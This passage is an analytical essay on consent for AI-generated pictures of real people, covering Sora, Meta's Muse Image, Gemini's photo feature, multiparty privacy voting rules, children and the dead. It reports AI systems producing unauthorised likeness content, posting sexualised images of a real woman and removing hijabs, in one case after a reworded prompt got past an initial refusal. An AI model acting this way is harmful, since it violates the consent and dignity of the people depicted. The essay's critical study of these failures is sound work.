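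OpenAI expanded the controls over the following months. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it promised extra safeguards for videos with characters. By March 2026, owners could also choose stricter safeguards that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Blocking a user had at first only stopped that person from seeing the owner's profile and sending messages. By March it also stopped them from using the owner's character, so an owner who had chosen "everyone" could exclude a former partner. For pets and invented personas, owners had been able to allow everyone except certain users since October, as Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* (2025) describes.

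Sora came closer to valid consent than any checkbox could, but it mostly collected consent in advance. An owner who chose "everyone" accepted scenes that nobody had thought of yet. Owners could see drafts, which partly made up for this because they could object before the creator published anything. Axios writes that owners could "approve the usage or delete the video", while OpenAI describes only reviewing and deleting a video after it exists. The difference matters when the owner would never have allowed the video, because by the time they can delete it, the creator has already seen it and may have saved it.

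The identity check also had weaknesses. Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company that sells protection against this kind of attack, told TIME that it had got past Sora's safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours. Most people who want to tease a colleague won't go to such trouble, and even an imperfect check is very useful. If ten of the 100 people without permission in the example above could fake an approval, instead of one, the probability that an approved request has permission would fall from 99.8% to 98.2%. The harm is worse for the few people whose likeness an impostor registers, because the impostor then controls who may use it and the real person may not know that it exists.

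On March 23, 2026, OpenAI described a second way to depict real people in Sora, the attestation rule for photos of family and friends. Users also had to confirm that they had the right to upload the photo. This let them depict relatives and friends who would never record their faces in an app, but it dropped nearly all the safeguards that made characters trustworthy. People in uploaded photos had not recorded themselves or chosen an audience, and OpenAI's description includes no way for them to see the drafts.

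OpenAI compensated by setting stricter limits on videos made from such photos than on videos with characters, and stricter limits still when the photos showed children or young-looking people. The videos also always carried a watermark when shared. This approach was sound in principle, because the scenes a model allows should be milder when the evidence of consent is weaker. It is hard to know how well it worked in practice, because OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026, less than five weeks later.

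### Three days of Muse Image

Meta took nearly the opposite approach with the tagging feature of its Muse Image generator, which it launched on July 7, 2026. When a user of the Meta AI app tagged an adult's public Instagram account in a prompt, the system fetched photos from the account and built a picture from them. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes Meta's suggested uses, which included event invitations and mock-ups of joint creative projects.

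The user didn't need a photo of the person. According to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive*, "A username is enough." This removed even the weakest signal in the ranking, since a user who has to find and upload a photo has at least come across the person somewhere.

Meta had turned the feature on for all adults' public accounts. It didn't notify people when somebody made a picture of them, although FindLaw reported that they might be notified when another account directly reused one of their posts. They could turn the feature off under "Sharing and reuse", but this didn't remove existing pictures. The setting was still rolling out along with the generator, and MacRumors warned readers that they might not see it yet. Some people may therefore have been unable to opt out for a time without making their whole account private.

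On July 9 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members, and all other Instagram users, to opt out of the feature. The consumer group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. On July 10, a little over three days after the launch, Meta added a note to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. PPC Land points out that Meta didn't disclose how many pictures users had made or how many accounts they had drawn on.

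The withdrawal was narrower than some headlines suggested. In Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, said that Meta had removed the tagging but had not removed the pictures people had already made, and that the setting allowing others to remix a user's content was still on by default. Public anger may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. The same article mentions a report that the Indian government planned to examine whether the tool complied with India's deepfake rules.

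### Opt-in and opt-out, premise by premise

Under an opt-out rule, people are available for generated pictures until they object. Under an opt-in rule, they are unavailable until they agree. Meta never laid out its case for opt-out as an argument, but its statements that week contain the parts of one:

1. Tagging people is a useful creative tool.
2. It uses only photos that adults have made public.
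3. Anyone who objects can easily switch it off.
4. Safeguards block the harmful pictures.

The first premise is true, but it supports offering the feature, not the default. In Meta's examples, the invitation and the joint project, the user presumably knows the other person and could ask them. An opt-in rule would still allow those uses, and the user would only have to send one message. Users who expect the other person to refuse benefit most from not having to ask.

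The critics' best point about the second premise is that people who posted photos years ago could not have expected an image generator to use them. *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) attributes this argument to Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. These people did choose to make their photos public, but they were choosing who could see them. The photos also show people other than the account holder. A child in an adult's public post has no account and so no setting to change. Meta excluded the accounts of under-18s but, according to Ticong, did not explain what would happen to such a child.

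The third premise is the central one, because an opt-out system treats silence as agreement. That is reasonable only if the people who stay silent know about the choice and can act on it. Meta did not notify account holders when someone used their accounts, and those who had missed the news had no reason to look for the switch. The choice wasn't very specific either. One pair of switches covered both ordinary reuse on Instagram and AI pictures, so a dancer who liked other people remixing her videos could not refuse the AI pictures alone. Under the GDPR, silence and inactivity do not count as consent, though a company may try to rely on a different legal ground. *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* (Engadget, 2026) reported that the setting was switched on in France, and The Decoder described the opt-out approach as unlikely to survive in the EU.

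Defaults matter because most people never change them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 account holders would agree to let strangers make pictures of them and 700 would not, and that only a fifth of those who dislike the default change it, whether it allows such pictures or forbids them.

| | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Willing and available | 300 | 60 |
| Unwilling but available | 560 | 0 |
| Willing but unavailable | 0 | 240 |

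The 240 willing people whom opt-in excludes lose little, and a friend who wants a picture can ask them to opt in. But the 560 unwilling people whom opt-out includes may never learn that a picture of them exists. Opt-out would be easier to defend if nearly everyone were willing, or if mistakes were trivial and easy to reverse. That might be true of a feature that lets friends put party hats on each other, but it is hard to believe of one that lets any stranger place a person in any scene that passes the filters.

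Meta relied heavily on those filters. It told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people, and told The Guardian, in a statement quoted by Ticong, that users could report content that broke the rules. Such filters are worth having and would probably catch the crudest abuse. But a picture of two colleagues embracing on a beach is neither violent nor sexual, and whether it is defamatory depends on facts about their lives that the system doesn't have. Ticong raises the case of a small-business owner whose face appears in a false endorsement, which can look like any other advertisement. People also can't report a picture they don't know about.

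Another defence, from outside the company, was that the feature did nothing technologically new. Annie Chestnut Tutor of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that it only reduced friction (Tutor (2026), *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*). The law firm CMS also considered the technology not particularly novel (CMS (2026), *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI*). Anyone could indeed already save a photo from Instagram and upload it to a generator, so an opt-in rule at Meta would not have kept anybody's face out of other generators. But reducing friction matters, because many people who would type a colleague's username for a laugh would not bother to collect photos and open another app. Meta was also handing out photos that people had entrusted to it, whereas a user who uploads a saved photo has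 taken it out of its setting themselves.

The case for opt-in is therefore strong for any feature that looks people up, but some of its supporters went further. The talent agency CAA demanded that no third party use anyone's name, image or likeness without "clear, documented consent". Taken literally, that would forbid a cartoon of a senator as well as the portrait with the late father, and a user adding a missing friend to a group photo would first need the friend's documented consent. According to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, SAG-AFTRA wanted only that Instagram users have an easily noticed choice to opt in before anyone could use their pictures in this way, which is much easier to defend.

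Requiring an opt-in from everyone in the photos users upload is hardly possible, because the service usually can't contact them. For the family portrait and the missing friend, a reasonable substitute is to have the user attest to their consent and to limit the scene, as Sora's rule for family photos does. That isn't enough for the colleague's embrace, because the user ticking a box adds almost nothing and the colleague has to deal with the result at work.

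A social network could do better than that, because it can contact the person. Meta could have let users tag an account, then sent the generated picture to the account holder and released it to the user only if the account holder approved. Instagram already notifies people when their posts are reused, and could have sent these requests the same way. Many requests would have gone unanswered, which would have made the feature less fun and much less popular.

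## Consent when several people share the picture

Joint consent means that every depicted person agrees to appear in the particular scene with the other people in it, so separate permissions aren't enough. If each neighbour in the fourth test case has separately told the user, "Sure, make a picture of me," the user has permission to depict them both, but neither has agreed to the kiss.

### Appearing, company and act

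Someone who agrees to a composite scene agrees to being in a generated picture, to being shown with the other people in it, and to what it shows them doing together. The colleague in the third test case might be happy to be shown next to the user at the office party but object to the embrace. In the missing-friend case, one of the six friends may have divorced the seventh and want no new picture of the two of them together, however innocent.

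In logical terms, separate permissions show that for each person there is some scene they would accept. Joint consent requires a single scene that all of them accept. The neighbours might feel like this:

| Scene | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, as an astronaut | yes | yes |
| Together at a street party | yes | no |
| Kissing | no | no |

Each neighbour accepts some pictures, but there is no picture of them together that both accept. Two people who had opened their Sora characters to everyone were in a similar position, since neither had agreed to appear with the other.

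Written permissions can also omit who else may appear in the picture. Yan Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes that permission to use a likeness should stay attached to every later use, and that a system should check each use against the permitted purpose, channel, duration and form. This list doesn't cover the other people shown, so a record of joint consent would need an added entry for them, such as "with my sister" or "with anyone in the hiking club".

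Current AI systems seem able to follow such a record if someone writes it. Ren gave five assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi) a portrait of Ren, a fictional company's request to use it, and a note on the state of the permission. The note might show that Ren had refused, had withdrawn an earlier yes or had agreed only to a different purpose. When the prompt also stated the rule that every use needs valid authorisation, the assistants allowed none of 540 unauthorised requests in the main experiment. Without the rule, they wrote the requested advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases. ChatGPT wrote nine of the 12, each time adding a caveat about the licence.

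In a second experiment, assistants sometimes reasoned that an AI-generated image shows no real person, a mistake that matters more for composite scenes. Ren used an AI-generated portrait that was still recognisably Ren, had no licence on record, and came with a note that it was AI-generated. The assistants allowed its use in 5 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 when the note also named the company as the file's copyright holder. A user could exploit this mistake by making a harmless group picture, then uploading it and asking for an edit in which the people kiss. Ren tested only one person's likeness and asked for decisions and written briefs instead of pictures, so the experiment shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

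### Photos that belong to several people

Researchers studied a related problem on social networks long before image generators could handle faces well. Whoever uploads a group photo normally decides who can see it, although the photo also reveals where the others were and who they were with. Privacy in such cases is interdependent, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people share.

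Recognising that a photo concerns several people is easier than deciding what to do about it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available language models on 97 invented scenarios involving group photos, contact lists, shared calendars and similar data. Six of the models recognised in more than 90% of cases that the data belonged to several people. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. Sharing was wrong in every scenario, so a model that always objected would get full marks for judgement. The models also belong to the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and current ones may well do better.

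If the people in a photo disagree, a system needs a rule for combining their answers. Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, count each person's answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and take the average. They then offer several ways to decide:

- Under a veto ("full consensus"), the average must be 1, so a single no is enough to refuse.
- Under majority rule, more people must say yes than no. The paper's formula differs slightly from its description here, because it also accepts a tie.
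- Under the sensitivity rule, each person also rates how sensitive the photo is, from 0 to 1. The system allows access only if the average answer is higher than the average sensitivity.
- Under owner control, only the uploader's answer counts. This is how most social networks worked, and image generators mostly work this way now.

Hu and colleagues were reluctant to rely on a veto. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol have many friends in common and appear in a photo with Dave, who shares no friends with them. If each of the four lets only their own friends see the photo, a veto means nobody can see it, even though Dave hardly cares who does.

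### Voting on the missing friend

In the second test case, suppose all six friends in the group photo want to add the seventh and rate the picture's sensitivity at 0.25. The absent friend says no and rates it at 1. The average answer is 6/7, or 0.86, and the average sensitivity is (1 + 6 × 0.25) / 7, or 0.36. A veto stops the picture, while majority rule and the sensitivity rule both allow it.

The sensitivity rule should have protected the absent friend, but it averaged her rating with six low ones, so hers had little effect. The rule would have blocked the picture only if the other six had rated its sensitivity at 0.83 or more on average while still voting for it. She is also the only person whose face the system has to add, so the others have a poor claim to decide for her by majority vote.

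Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, avoid the averaging. Their system estimates how willing each person is to give way:

willingness = ½ × [(5 − *I*) / (5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*) / (5 + *S*)]

*S* is how sensitive the photo is for that person, and *I* is how much they care whether one particular viewer sees it. Both run from 0 to 5, and the system estimates them from privacy settings and the closeness of friendships. A person whose willingness is above 0.5 counts as ready to give way. The system then decides as follows:

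- If everyone is ready to give way, the majority decides, and the uploader breaks a tie.
- If the people who won't give way all want the same thing, they get it.
- If people on both sides won't give way, the system withholds the photo.

For a composite scene, *I* could measure how much it matters to someone who else is in the picture. If the absent friend scores 4 on both measures, her willingness is 0.11 and the system refuses the picture, whatever the others feel. If she scores 1 on both because she just finds edited photos a bit silly, her willingness is 0.67 and the system makes the picture the others want.

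| Rule | Absent friend objects strongly | Absent friend objects mildly |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | refuse | refuse |
| Majority | allow | allow |
| Average sensitivity | allow | allow |
| Willingness to give way | refuse | allow |

Such and Criado compared their rule with what people said they would do. Fifty participants each looked at ten photos, imagined being one of the people shown, and chose who should see the picture. The researchers then told them that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer, and asked whether they would give way. Their rule matched the 500 answers best, followed by the veto and then majority rule, and letting the uploader decide did worst. The friends were imagined, so the study may not capture how people would behave in a real argument. It still suggests that people give a friend's objection more weight than it would get under majority rule.

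The researchers considered the veto too strict because it blocks photos that people would have agreed to share after some negotiation. That criticism is weaker for composite scenes. Hiding a real photo keeps the other people in it from sharing a record of something that happened to them, but the six friends still have their group photo if the system refuses to add a seventh. A mild objection should therefore be enough to stop a generated picture, even if it shouldn't always stop someone from sharing a real one.

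### What a veto costs

The objection to a veto is that large groups rarely agree on anything. If each of four people would accept a scene with probability 0.9, and their answers are independent, the probability that all four accept it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

For seven people, the chance that everyone is willing drops to 48%. If each person must also reply, and only 60% of willing people do, as in the earlier example of sending pictures out for approval, the system gets approval from all members of a group of four only about 9% of the time.

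Majority rule, which requires at least three of the four people to say yes, would approve about 95% of the four-person pictures. But nearly a third of the approved pictures would include someone who had said no.

The four people's answers are probably not independent, because they concern the same picture. Suppose that nine in ten requests are for harmless scenes, which each person accepts with probability 0.98, and the rest are for awkward ones, which each accepts with probability 0.18. Each person still accepts 90% of all requests, but all four agree to 92% of the harmless scenes and almost none of the awkward ones, or 83% of requests overall. A veto then blocks far fewer requests than the simple calculation suggests, and most of those it blocks should be blocked. However the answers are related, the overall figure must lie between 60%, if no two people ever object to the same picture,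 and 90%, if they always object together.

People also influence each other. Someone who hears that three friends have already agreed may say yes to avoid spoiling the fun, which makes the consent less free. Such and Criado based their rule partly on earlier findings that people tend to back down when a friend objects, so one person's refusal can sway the others too. A service that collects approvals should ask each person separately, without showing them the others' answers.

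Most image generators can't ask anyone but the user, so they can respect a depicted person's veto only if they know that person objects. Any known objection should settle the matter, however many others are in favour. If a user writes that Priya hates being in pictures with her ex-husband but that it will be hilarious, the system should leave her out.

### Giving each person control of their own face

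*Face/Off* (Ilia, Polakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a system meant to make a vote among the people in a photo unnecessary. It finds the faces in the photo, looks up each person's privacy setting and blurs the faces that a given viewer may not see. Each person can therefore decide who sees their own face without overruling the others. Processing took about 0.05 seconds per photo on an ordinary computer. When 34 participants looked at photos of their own contacts with one face hidden, they failed to identify the hidden person 87.35% of the time. In the remaining cases they recognized the person anyway, so hiding a face doesn't always make someone unidentifiable.

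Later systems made such permissions depend on the situation. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey of photo privacy on social networks, describes one, HideMe, that takes into account the time, the place and the relationships between people. This comes closer to consent to being pictured with particular people, because a person could treat photos with colleagues differently from photos with family.

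An image generator could do something similar by leaving out anyone who refuses or replacing them with an invented person. This works for the missing friend, since leaving her out gives the original photo, and for an invented crowd at a concert. It fails for the neighbours' kiss. If the second neighbour refuses and the system puts a stranger in their place, the picture shows the first neighbour kissing a stranger, which the first neighbour never agreed to. People can decide separately whether their own faces appear, but replacing one person in a kiss changes what the picture implies about the other.

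### "My family" in Gemini

Google's Gemini app lets users easily depict people they know. In April 2026, Google connected its image generator to Google Photos for paying subscribers in the United States. On June 29, it made the feature free for all eligible US users (Sharon, 2026, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*). On its *Personal Intelligence* page, Google invites users to bring "you and your loved ones into new scenes" without uploading anything.

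Google Photos can group pictures that show the same face. The user marks their own face and can label the others with names and relationships. They can then ask Gemini to "Make a claymation image of my family", an example in PetaPixel's *Google Now Lets Gemini Generate Images From Your Google Photos*. Gemini uses the labels to find reference photos of the right people. Users can check which photos it chose and pick different ones, according to heise online.

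Google stresses that users are in control and that connecting their photos is optional, but the account holder makes that choice. Neither Sharon's announcement nor Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* describes a way to ask or notify the people labeled in the photos. The help page for image generation, *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, only tells users not to violate other people's privacy rights.

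The labelled people are also affected by how Google uses the generated pictures. Google does not train models outside Google Photos directly on the pictures in a user's library, but according to the privacy hub, it may train on summaries, inferences and generated media based on the library when the user connects it to other Google services. A generated picture of a user's friend could therefore become training material without the friend knowing the picture exists.

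This is still a much better design than Meta's tagging feature, which worked on strangers. A library full of someone's photos is decent evidence that the user knows them, and for a clay family portrait that is probably enough. It is weaker evidence of their current relationship. Libraries go back many years and include former partners, estranged brothers and other people's children, and a label stays until the user changes it. The user also writes the labels, so they can falsely tell Gemini that a colleague is their partner without the colleague knowing. A user who types "family" also skips selecting and uploading each photo, which would at least show them who they are about to depict.

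Labels can also make it easier to edit a real photo. Google suggests that Google Photos users type a request to open a friend's eyes and make her smile, which the software does using other pictures of her. Most people would be grateful for open eyes, but adding a smile to someone who was angry or grieving changes how she appears to have felt towards the people around her.

The feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to Google's Personal Intelligence page. In Texas and Illinois, users cannot connect Google Photos to Gemini because of state privacy laws, according to Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation*. These gaps are weaker evidence of a consent problem than the photography blog PhotoWorkout suggests in *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* (2026),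 which treats them as a virtual admission. Sorting a library by face can cause legal trouble even if nobody generates a picture from it. An earlier Google Photos tool was also missing in Texas and Illinois, and Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* linked its absence to lawsuits over biometric data.

PhotoWorkout is on firmer ground when it objects that the friends and children in a library never agreed to any of this.

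### Children

Parents make many decisions about pictures of their children, and it is ordinary for a parent to turn a daughter into a cartoon superhero. But the worst misuse of image generators also involves children, so companies have been stricter with images of children than with images of adults. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it banned edits to uploaded photos of children. A year later, its Sora app accepted family photos that included children, under tighter limits than for adults.

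Google's practice is less clear. A developer who wanted to sell illustrated portraits of children wrote in Google's developer forum, in *Content policy clarification*, that one of Google's image models had accepted all 24 test requests with photos of the developer's own children, but the developer still had to ask whether Google allowed this. According to Workalizer's *Navigating Gemini's Child Safety Policies*, other users have been told that their photo "contains a minor" and that the content policies don't permit it, often when they wanted a video. Workalizer is a software vendor and the forum post describes a single small test, so neither is a sound basis for inferring a general rule. Stricter treatment of video would make sense, though, for the reasons OpenAI gave with Sora.

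Google's age limits for the photo feature apply to users, not to the children in an adult's library. Its Personal Intelligence page requires users to be over 18, whereas Thurrott's *Google Expands Gemini Personalized Image Creation* reports that anyone in the US aged 13 or older can generate personalised images. Google may be able to tell which people in a library are children, because its privacy hub mentions guessing the ages of those who appear most often.

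A complete ban is easy to explain and gives abusers fewer ways to misuse the system. It also rules out a portrait of a grandmother with the grandchild she never met, and it leaves parents to find a less careful product. For ordinary scenes, it seems better to let a parent decide and to restrict what the picture may show. The system should refuse anything sexual or romantic with a child in it, whatever the parent says, and be quick to refuse scenes that humiliate the child or put them in danger.

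Parental permission also has to cover the other people in the picture. A mother can speak for her own son in a picture of his football team, but not for the other ten players. Separated parents may disagree, and a user who uploads a child's photo may be an uncle or a neighbour. A system can't resolve any of this from the photo, but it can keep pictures with several children close to the original, for instance by brightening a rainy team photo but not moving the team to a beach. An older child's objection, such as a fifteen-year-old's, should count even if both parents like the picture.

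### The dead

The late father in the family portrait can't consent, but the user's living sister can. She may not want to be shown beside a father she has just buried, or one she stopped speaking to. Her permission matters for the same reason as anyone else's, and if she refuses, the user can have a portrait with just the father.

Somebody else has to judge what the father would have wanted, and his children are usually well placed to do so. Their wish for such a picture is normal. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) cites earlier work finding that nearly 96% of people keep up some bond with the dead, for example through dreams or by talking at a grave. It also describes how the family of Chris Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting, used AI to make a video of him addressing the court in his killer's case. The judge said he loved it. The video went much further than a picture of a father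 standing between his children, which attributes very little to him. It attributed words to Pelkey, including words of forgiveness, that might influence the court's decision.

The best-known objections to generated pictures of the dead came from their families. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* reports that Zelda Williams begged people to stop sending her Sora videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. OpenAI also agreed to take down videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained of disrespectful depictions. The dead can't opt in, so an opt-in rule like Sora's has to give that right to someone else. Zelda Williams's complaint doesn't depend on who inherits that right, because the fake videos strangers sent her were hurtful to her regardless of what her father would have thought of them.

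An estate can speak for a famous person who has died, but most people leave behind several relatives who may disagree. Suppose the user in the first test case wants to add their mother, whom their father divorced twenty years before he died. His widow might find the portrait painful, and he might have hated it. The widow isn't in the picture, so the rule that every depicted person must agree gives her no say. The portrait is probably none of her business if the user only hangs it at home, but she has good reason to ask them to take it down if they post it online on the anniversary of his death.

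Few services seem prepared for such a request. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined public information about 93 systems for recreating the dead, including pets. They found little about consent or who had authority to create a recreation for 82 of the systems, and little about how to object for 82. They argue that initial permission isn't enough, because a recreation can pass from the family to strangers and relatives may later disagree about it. A still portrait needs less supervision than a talking replica, but a widow who finds one of her husband online should at least be able to report it without proving that she is the person shown.

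## What the scene says about the people in it

A composite scene can be false even when every face in it is accurate, because viewers also infer how the people are connected. A 1950 leaflet against Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland combined two separate photographs so that he appeared to be listening to Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. Neither man was doing anything remarkable, and the picture was damaging only because they seemed to be together. Tydings lost his seat that November, although his opponents had also attacked him in many other ways.

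A picture of the two neighbours kissing implies that they know each other, that they were together in person and that both wanted to kiss. All of this comes from one word in the user's prompt, not from the two uploaded photos. The picture also implies things about people who aren't in it. If the neighbours are married to others, viewers will conclude that they are cheating on their spouses. Bariach and colleagues mention generated pictures of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fuelled conspiracy theories online. A picture of the Pope alone would have done much less to fuel them.

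Viewers take a realistic picture of two people kissing for a photograph, so they believe the kiss happened. They don't take a cartoon for a record of an event, but a cartoon of two colleagues kissing still suggests to coworkers that somebody thinks the two are attracted to each other.

### Changing one thing at a time

The same embrace can be sweet or humiliating, depending on who sends the picture to whom. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity makes this more precise by describing any transfer of personal information with five parameters:

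- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the terms of transmission, for example that the recipient will keep it confidential or that the subject has agreed

Each setting has norms for all five, and a transfer that breaks one of them normally violates privacy even if it follows the other four. A doctor may send a patient's blood test to a specialist, but sending the same test to the patient's employer is wrong, even though only the recipient has changed.

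*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies this way of thinking to AI-generated videos. In its opening example, a friend makes a video of you dancing and sends it to a group chat you belong to. In a second version the friend posts the video publicly, and in a third the creator is a stranger. The dancing stays the same, but most people would like the public video less and find the stranger's rather creepy.

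The table does the same with three of the test cases. The top row describes a harmless version of each, and every row below it changes one parameter of that version.

| | Colleague's embrace | Neighbours' kiss | Councillor's envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | The two are a couple, and the user sends the picture to the colleague to keep between them | The neighbours are married to each other and asked a friend for an anniversary card | Both act in a village play about corruption, and the director prints the scene in the programme with their agreement |
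| Other sender | The colleague's former partner sends it | A stranger puts it through their door | The councillor's opponent hands it to the audience |
| Other recipient | The office group chat gets it | The whole street gets it | Voters who have never heard of the play get it |
| Other subject | The colleague is only a colleague | Each neighbour is married to someone else | The shopkeeper isn't in the play |
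| Other information | They are in bed | They are having sex | The councillor gropes the shopkeeper, which nobody does in the play |
| Other terms | The colleague has asked the user to delete it | Nobody asked for a card | The programme doesn't mention that the scene is from the play |

Nine of the fifteen changed versions have a different sender, recipient or terms but the same picture as the harmless one. An image generator therefore can't distinguish good uses from bad ones by inspecting the picture. It has access to the requesting account and the faces, but usually has no information about the recipient or the terms. It has the most information about what the picture reveals, because it draws the scene itself, so a company can still be careful about what a picture shows even if it can't control where the picture goes.

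Nissenbaum's theory fits composite scenes imperfectly. She developed it for real information, such as medical records, and a picture of an embrace that never happened contains no information about the colleague's love life. The picture still breaks the same norms, because the people in the group chat treat it as if it were real information. A composite scene also shows several people, and one may object to sharing that another accepts. For example, if one neighbour shows the anniversary card to her sister, her husband may mind.

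### Ordering the scenes

Some scenes do harm only if people believe they are real, while others do harm even when everyone knows a computer made them. A useful ordering has to distinguish the two.

| Scene | If viewers believe it | If they know it is generated |
|---|---|---|
| Standing side by side | They assume the people have met | Usually nothing |
| Affection, such as an embrace or a kiss | They suspect a relationship | Teasing, and unwelcome attention from whoever made it |
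| Sex | They think they have seen the person's sex life | Most of the violation remains |
| Crime, such as a bribe | They may shun, sack or report the person | Little, if it is clearly a joke or a comment |
| Humiliation, such as crawling on a leash | They lose respect for the person | Most of the humiliation remains |
| Breach of a religious or social norm | Anything from a raised eyebrow to violence | Often still an insult to the person's beliefs |

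Standing side by side is normally the mildest scene and affection comes next, but sex, crime and humiliation have no fixed order. If voters believe the picture of the envelope, it can end the councillor's career. A picture of the councillor crawling on a leash probably won't, but proving it fake would repair much less of the damage than it would for the envelope picture. Bariach and colleagues cite earlier deepfake research in which private people shown in sexual scenes had trouble at work and in finding jobs. Breaches of a norm have no fixed place in the order at all, because the norm differs from person to person.

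Affection is the hardest category to write a rule for, because it includes a large share of the pictures people want. Two adults in swimwear holding each other at sunset suggest a romance, while a father with his arm around his daughter or two footballers hugging after a goal do not. For the colleague's embrace, the system could offer a milder scene, such as the two of them with their arms around each other's shoulders at the office party. A user who only wanted a friendly picture would lose very little.

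Some apps sell a ready-made effect that turns two uploaded portraits into a short clip of the two people hugging or kissing. The effect is popular for good reasons, since it can show somebody in the arms of a grandparent they lost as a child. But because the user doesn't have to write a prompt, the app has no indication of who the people are or what the clip is for. The clip also implies more than a still picture would. A still of an embrace leaves open who started it, while in a clip both people lean in, so both seem to want it. The developer chose the scene in advance and should therefore foresee the results. It is defensible to offer a hug for any two people, but a kiss on the mouth only if the app has some evidence that they are a couple.

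### The same scene with other people in it

Even a picture of two people standing side by side can be dangerous. A picture of a gang member chatting with a detective could get the gang member killed, and a picture of a juror having lunch with the defendant could stop a trial.

In November 2023, relatives in Kohistan, a mountainous area of northern Pakistan, killed an eighteen-year-old woman after pictures of her with a man circulated online. Police said someone had doctored the pictures. A filter for nudity or violence would not block a picture of a man and a woman sitting together. Such a picture is also enough for blackmail, because the blackmailer only has to threaten to send it to the pictured woman's father.

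The norm that made those pictures deadly is a terrible one, but the woman in the picture lives under it whether or not the generator's developer approves of it. It is therefore reasonable for an image generator to take the norm into account when the user reveals it, for example by writing that the woman's family will be furious. Refusing every picture of an unrelated man and woman, however, would deprive most of the world's users of ordinary pictures for no benefit.

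What people are shown wearing can matter as much as who they are shown with. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued the AI company xAI and the social network X on November 18, 2026, over pictures made by xAI's chatbot Grok. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), alleges that in early January several X users replied to a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab by asking Grok for sexual pictures of her, and that Grok posted them. Some showed her in bikinis or lingerie, one showed her without her hijab and original outfit, and others had a racial slur and a derogatory word on her forehead. According to Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*, she had taken the photo at the inauguration of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

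These allegations are unproven, and xAI had not commented when Estadão reported on the suit. Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers treat the removal of the hijab as a wrong of its own, writing that it "was not incidental to the sexualization" and that it targeted her religious identity. Removing it seems wrong even in a picture that leaves the rest of her clothes on. A woman who covers her hair in front of strangers has decided not to let them see it, even if uncovered hair means nothing to someone who doesn't wear a hijab.

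Other women have had similar experiences. Reader Supported News' *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes an account with over 180,000 followers that replied to a picture of three women by telling Grok to remove their hijabs. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, and the pictures in her complaint include some of her in a bikini with swastikas, according to the Associated Press. The bikini would degrade many women, but the swastikas are especially insulting to her because she is Jewish.

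Companies seem to have built their filters around nudity. On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a test in which it asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused at first because it could not change people's appearance without their consent, then removed the hijab when the tester asked for a more "western" look. Claude, which can't edit images, said it would not make such an edit.

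*Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, but that ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress exposes the body, whereas removing a hijab only changes a head covering. The woman in the test wasn't real, so nobody was wronged. The chatbots may be stricter with photos of real people, but ChatGPT's reason would also apply to a real woman.

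Unlike most social norms a person follows, wearing a head covering is visible in a photo. A portrait doesn't show, for example, that a man is a recovering alcoholic who would hate to be pictured with a glass of whisky. But a hijab or turban in the reference photo is fairly good evidence of how the person wants others to see them, which suggests they would not consent to its removal. A good default is to keep head coverings in any picture of somebody other than the user, so if the sister in the family portrait wears one, the generator has to keep it. Tests reported by Dawn found that AI photo tools removed hijabs even when users had not asked for it.

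### What people find acceptable

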